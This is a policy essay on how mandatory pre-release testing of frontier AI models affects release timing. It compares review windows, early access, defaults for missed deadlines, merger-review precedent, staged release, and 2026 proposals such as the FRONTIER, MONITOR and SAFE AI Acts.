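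Transluce's pilot with OpenAI gives it less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the pilot doesn't meet that pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described it as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

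Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait before a release because they already know the company's systems, so they need less set-up for each model, and because they can test checkpoints while training continues. Charnock and colleagues point out that such tests needn't delay the release. But the pilots are too new to have produced any figures on release dates, and most examine how a company trains and monitors its models, not whether a particular model is safe to launch. METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than an assessment of one model at its launch. A company might need both, since the periodic review wouldn't replace the final tests for cyber or biological risks.

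Hosting evaluators also takes up the developer's time. Engineers have to explain systems, arrange access and supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow other work. If the same engineers are repairing a model's safeguards, the model will be ready later, even if the evaluators finish long before the launch.

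## Designing evaluation rules for each kind of delay

Embedded evaluators bring a release forward only if the review was delaying it. Most other remedies also work for only one kind of delay.

### When the review sets the release date

Hiring more reviewers is the natural remedy, and the drug review records suggest that adding staff saves more time than setting deadlines. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, so doubling that through fees would cost five large developers $3 million each, a small sum by the industry's standards. A fixed annual fee is safer than a fee per approval because the reviewer earns the same whether or not a model passes.

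Hiring experts is harder than getting funding. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) analysed a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan expects CAISI to have more trouble hiring people whom AI companies also want, and setting up computers for classified work, than getting computing power. Special hiring rules would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the government should start building this expertise before it needs it, because it can't do so in days or even months.

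A reviewer can also reduce waiting time by changing the order of its queue. Suppose three models arrive on the same day. Two need five days of tests each, and a more dangerous one needs 20. If the team starts with the dangerous model, the reviews end on days 20, 25 and 30. If it starts with the other two, they end on days 5, 10 and 30. The dangerous model waits ten days longer, but each of the others finishes 20 days sooner. Giving priority to risk should therefore mean testing dangerous models for longer, not necessarily testing them first. But if the dangerous model's developer will be ready to release it on day 20 and the other developers won't be ready until day 40, starting with the dangerous model delays nobody.

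Early access and parallel testing can save more days than any of this. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could share a model with outside testers before or during CAISI's review. If those testers include foreign governments, the plan would prevent a repeat of the White House's request to keep models from the British institute.

### When the developer isn't ready

If a developer needs another three weeks to repair its safeguards, a faster review won't bring the release forward, and a longer or deeper one should add little delay if it ends within those three weeks. Reviewers could use that time for slow work, such as trying better prompts or attacking a safeguard that has held so far.

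A fixed window wastes time that could be used for testing if it closes while the developer is still preparing the model for release. The rule could instead let testing continue until 30 days have passed and the developer has declared itself ready. The developer's engineers would have to spend more time answering testers' questions. A developer could also declare itself ready early to end the testing sooner, so a false declaration should carry a penalty.

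### When the requirements take most of the time

The remedies for requirement time are clear standards, advice before submission and tests that several agencies accept. Beijing credited personal guidance for halving its average filing time. American developers face a similar problem with overlapping rules. Khan notes that the state laws, the EU's code of practice and CAISI's arrangements use different definitions, thresholds and report formats.

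Suppose three agencies want the same biological test, which takes five days to run and two to write up. If each insists on its own run, the developer spends 21 days on testing. If all three accept one run and ask only for separate write-ups, it spends 11. The ten days saved bring the release forward only if the tests were on the critical path. Any fault in a shared test also affects all three agencies' results, and Khan warns that companies can influence one common standard more easily than several.

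Agencies could also borrow the idea of a certification basis from aviation and fix the list of tests when the reviewer first gets the model. They should be able to change the list later if new evidence of danger appears, but not because an official has a new preference.

### When nobody knows the cause

It would be premature to choose between these remedies on the evidence from 2026, since the cause of several delays is still in doubt. The cheapest first step is to record both sides' clocks, starting with the first release under a new rule. A useful record would contain:

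- the day the reviewer could first use each version of the model
- the date of every question and every answer
- the days the reviewer started and finished testing
- the developer's forecast of when it would be ready, written before the review began, and the actual date
- the start and end of any test the developer ran only because of the rule
- the date of each stage of release

The forecast helps analysts detect pacing. If a developer expected to be ready on day 40 but was ready on day 60, an analyst has a reason to ask why.

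The FDA publishes averages for medical devices, but five AI developers releasing three models a year each would produce only 15 records annually, so it makes sense to publish them individually. Publication could wait until 90 days after release, because attackers might infer from an unusually long review that testers had found something. The dates reveal very little about how a model works.

### Setting a window from ten readiness dates

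Suppose a regulator has records showing how many days after training the developers of ten past models were ready to release them: 20, 26, 31, 35, 38, 44, 49, 57, 70 and 110. It is considering review windows of 14, 30 and 90 days and assumes that the reviewer would use the full window. The table compares access on day 10 with access on the day the developer is ready. The averages cover all ten releases, including those with no delay.

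| Window | Releases delayed, access on day 10 | Average delay | Releases delayed, access at readiness | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 of 10 | 0.4 days | 10 of 10 | 14 days |
| 30 days | 5 of 10 | 5 days | 10 of 10 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 9 of 10 | 53 days | 10 of 10 | 90 days |

A 30-day window with early access delays releases less on average than a 14-day window with late access. If these dates are even roughly realistic, the companies that wanted 14 days in the argument over Executive Order 14409 could have saved more time by handing over their models sooner.

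If the regulator decides to delay no more than two releases in ten, the review must end by day 31, when the third developer is ready. The window is then 21 days and the average delay is 1.6 days. A limit on the average delay would work similarly.

It could also weigh each extra day of testing against the delay it causes. With early access, an extra day delays only developers that are already waiting. Extending testing from 14 to 30 days adds 4.6 days to the average delay, or about 0.3 days per extra day of testing. Extending it from 30 to 90 days adds 48 days, or 0.8 per extra day. With late access, each extra day of testing always adds a full day of delay.

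Keeping the review open until the developer is ready does better still. The five models that are ready before day 40 get 30 days of testing, as before. The other five get 34, 39, 47, 60 and 100 days. Average testing time rises from 30 to 43 days, and the average delay stays at five days.

The calculation leaves out some things that would lengthen the delays. If the reviewer needs four more days with the final version of each model, all ten releases are late and the average delay under the 30-day window rises from 5 days to 7.2. Failed reviews would add more. Ten models are also a small sample. If a window would have delayed two of them, the long-run share of delayed releases could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

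Because of pacing, the readiness dates also have to come from before the rule, or from models it doesn't cover.

### What happens when time runs out

A deadline needs a rule for reviews that miss it. Suppose a team tests one model at a time, taking 15 days for each, and three models arrive on the same day. All three developers will be ready to release on day 20, and the review deadline is day 30. The first two reviews end in time, on days 15 and 30, but the third would end on day 45.

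| Rule for a missed deadline | Third model comes out | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance by default | Day 30 | None |
| Refusal by default | Day 45 | 15 days |
| Extension of up to 10 days | Day 40 | 10 days |

Under clearance by default, the team would probably spend ten days on each model rather than leave one untested, so a staff shortage would lead to three rushed reviews. This is a concern because drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later. A developer also benefits from answering questions slowly under this rule, unless the clock stops while the reviewer waits.

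Refusal by default prevents a release before the test is finished, but it also makes the developer wait when the government is short of staff. Officials have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a dangerous release and will rarely notice one that came two weeks late. A separate penalty on the agency could restore some pressure to finish on time, as the cap on the nuclear regulator's fees is meant to do.

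An extension for cause is the best of the three, if the law defines what counts as a cause. A dangerous test result, a missing answer or a substantial change to the model should count. A full queue is a harder case, because the third model still comes out untested if it never counts, and the agency can extend every review if it always does. Allowing one short extension per model, with a public record of each, would limit both problems.

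The default could also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Clearance by default is therefore much easier to defend for hosted models than for models with downloadable weights.

### The precedent of American merger review

US merger law starts with a short review of large mergers and extends it for a few. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. An agency that wants more information can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. To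 stop the merger after that, the agency has to persuade a court.

The agencies issue second requests for about 2 or 3% of the mergers reported to them. Complying often takes months, so companies try hard to avoid one. If the agency has nearly finished its review by day 30, the buyer can withdraw its notification and refile within two business days without paying another fee, which starts a new 30-day wait.

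Suppose the companies would take 120 days to comply with a second request. If they get one on day 30, they can merge on day 180. If they refile on day 32 and the extra month satisfies the agency, they can merge on day 62. If the agency instead issues a second request on day 62, they have to wait until day 212. Counting only days, refiling is worthwhile if it has at least a 21% chance of success. In the official count, a successful refiling looks like a 30-day review, although the companies waited 62 days.

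The agencies can also end the wait early for harmless mergers. They suspended this practice in February 2021 and resumed it only in 2025, so for four years the 30 days were effectively a minimum for most deals. In August 2021, the FTC faced a surge of notifications and began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation would continue after the wait ended and that they would merge at their own risk. Clearance by default let these companies close their deals but did not assure them that the deals would stand. An AI developer would be in the same position if it released a model on day 31 and the government withdrew it on day 40.

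The two-stage structure is worth copying for AI. A short test for every covered model would keep most delays small, and a specific finding could trigger a longer test. Both stages would have to be much shorter than in merger review, because a developer that releases a model every four months can't wait six months for a second stage. A model may also change several times during its review, unlike a merger, which stays roughly the same.

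### Staged release

Staged release can reduce the loss from a long review. Suppose a developer is ready on day 45 and the review ends on day 61. If approved customers who account for 30% of the expected use get the model on day 45, the loss is about the same as if everyone had waited 11 days instead of 16. The developer also learns how its safeguards work in practice, as OpenAI hoped to do during the GPT-5.6 preview.

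The best case for staged release is in cybersecurity. If hospitals and software companies get a model before the public does, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can exploit them. The length of the first stage should depend on how long these repairs take, which may be longer than the tests take.

The small group of users in a preview will miss many faults that the public would find, and companies that get access first gain an advantage over their competitors. A preview with no end date can become a ban on public release that nobody has formally ordered. The law could make the restriction expire on a set date unless the reviewer gives a reason to extend it.

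The effect of a rule also depends on how it defines release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts letting a third party use a model as deployment, unless the access is mainly for evaluation or development. Under that definition, a preview for paying customers would already require the developer to publish its report on the model, but giving METR access to evaluate the model would not.

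### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities and risks "before or when deploying" it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill doesn't require the developer to wait for a reviewer, so any ordinary delay from it would be requirement time.

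The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This private reviewer would assess the company continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time, so it wouldn't need to start from scratch at each launch. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. A cautious developer might therefore wait for the verifier's opinion before a launch, even though the bill doesn't require it.

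The Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and another 90 on a final one, for a total of 135 days before needing a fresh finding. Each order would have to explain its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic got much less than this in June, when the government's letter about Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern. But these protections would apply only to formal orders, so they wouldn't help a company that delayed a launch because an official asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

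The bill gives the government 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Its summary lists no funding, but Bullock says an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Private verifiers would need less public money, but few qualified ones exist. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which makes the shortage more urgent. If all the developers look for auditors in the same month, some will have to wait or accept less experienced ones.

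Rep. Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The bill's July version would have overridden parts of the state laws on frontier AI. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, asked Congress to keep those laws until the federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying* from Trahan's office. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws but still sets no binding safety standards.

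### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. They describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

Of all the proposals, licensing depends most on a good deadline. If a developer can't release without approval, every day in a queue could delay a finished model, so remedies for slow review become urgent. A licensing law would need both a time limit and a rule for missed deadlines, because without a limit, inaction would amount to refusal. Private testers could expand faster than a government office, but the official who grants approval could still delay the release after they finish.

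Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release.

Embedded testers solve the problem of late access. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies, as many as METR has at Anthropic, would take 30 people, plus the specialists for classified tests. That seems achievable. But requiring tests before internal use could cause more delay than testing before release. Developers use new models to write code and improve safeguards, so if they have to wait ten days to use one internally, they may also be ready to launch later.

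The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would not start for 18 months. A developer with a four-month cycle would release four or five models in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. It would at least give CAISI time to hire testers, without whom mandatory tests would only create a queue. Congress could use the interval to begin recording how much time reviewers and developers each take. Beyer was still asking experts for suggestions when the outline came out, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

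### The companies' own plans

OpenAI's June plan would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The law would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan's main criticism is that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. For catastrophic risks, publishing the evaluation or suing the developer afterwards would come too late. Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to finish every review or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The second is more realistic, because even a well-funded office can receive three models in one week.

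The plan would sensibly limit the delay from any one review, set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and add duties only as CAISI became able to carry them out. But while the limit would protect developers from a slow reviewer, it would not protect the time for testing. If a developer handed over its model late, the whole testing window could still be lost.

Anthropic's position has been less consistent. In June, Khan notes, it proposed a testing system like the aviation regulator's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a draft Anthropic bill leaked in October would instead let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

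Requiring a government to go to court to block a launch resembles merger law, but merger agencies can first make companies wait and hand over evidence. A government that had to win in court before a launch, with no guaranteed time to test the model, would usually be too late. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

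| Proposal | Clock | Who tests | If no one has finished testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | No wait before release; emergency orders last 45 or 90 days | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The developer may release |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests before internal use and release; most measures start after 18 months | Government evaluators inside companies | Should depend on a clear rule in the final text |
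| OpenAI's plan | Evaluation within a legal time limit | CAISI | The developer may release once time runs out |

### Objections to mandatory review

Critics worry that any waiting period helps rivals who don't have to wait. In the ten-release example, a 30-day window with early access delays release by five days on average, about 4% of a four-month cycle. With late access, the delay is a quarter of the cycle, which could help a foreign competitor a lot. A voluntary system can be worse for competition at home, because a developer that cooperates may wait while a rival that refuses releases its model. A compulsory system removes this difference but can still favour whichever company's model the reviewer tests first.

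More people inside the industry may accept a slower pace than this objection assumes. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They might still oppose a delay that applied only to their own company.

Pacing is a more serious problem for the idea that extra review adds little delay while developers have slack. Suppose the review always ends on day 40, so a developer that could have been ready on day 31 lets its work run until then. The records will show no delay from the review. An official may conclude from them that there is room for a longer review, move its end to day 50, and find a year later that developers are ready on day 50. Ending reviews early whenever possible would help, because it would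 give developers a reason to be ready early too.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, could make a review quick and useless. CAISI would need people who have worked at AI companies, and under OpenAI's plan it would develop its methods with those companies. Khan therefore recommends cooling-off periods, rules against staff working on their former employers' models, and published methods over which the government has the final say. If companies choose and pay private verifiers, Bullock expects the verifiers to compete over who causes the least trouble, unless the government supervises them closely. The July FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but it may also make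 them slow.

Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could create a market of certified auditors. This would avoid the conflict of interest over payment but would put all the work in one queue.

A tight deadline can also lead a reviewer to drop its slowest tests, which may be the most important. Reviewers should therefore publish a list of the tests they hadn't finished when a model was released, with sensitive details removed, and complete them afterwards. If the late tests keep finding serious problems, the review window is too short, regardless of how much delay the clocks record.
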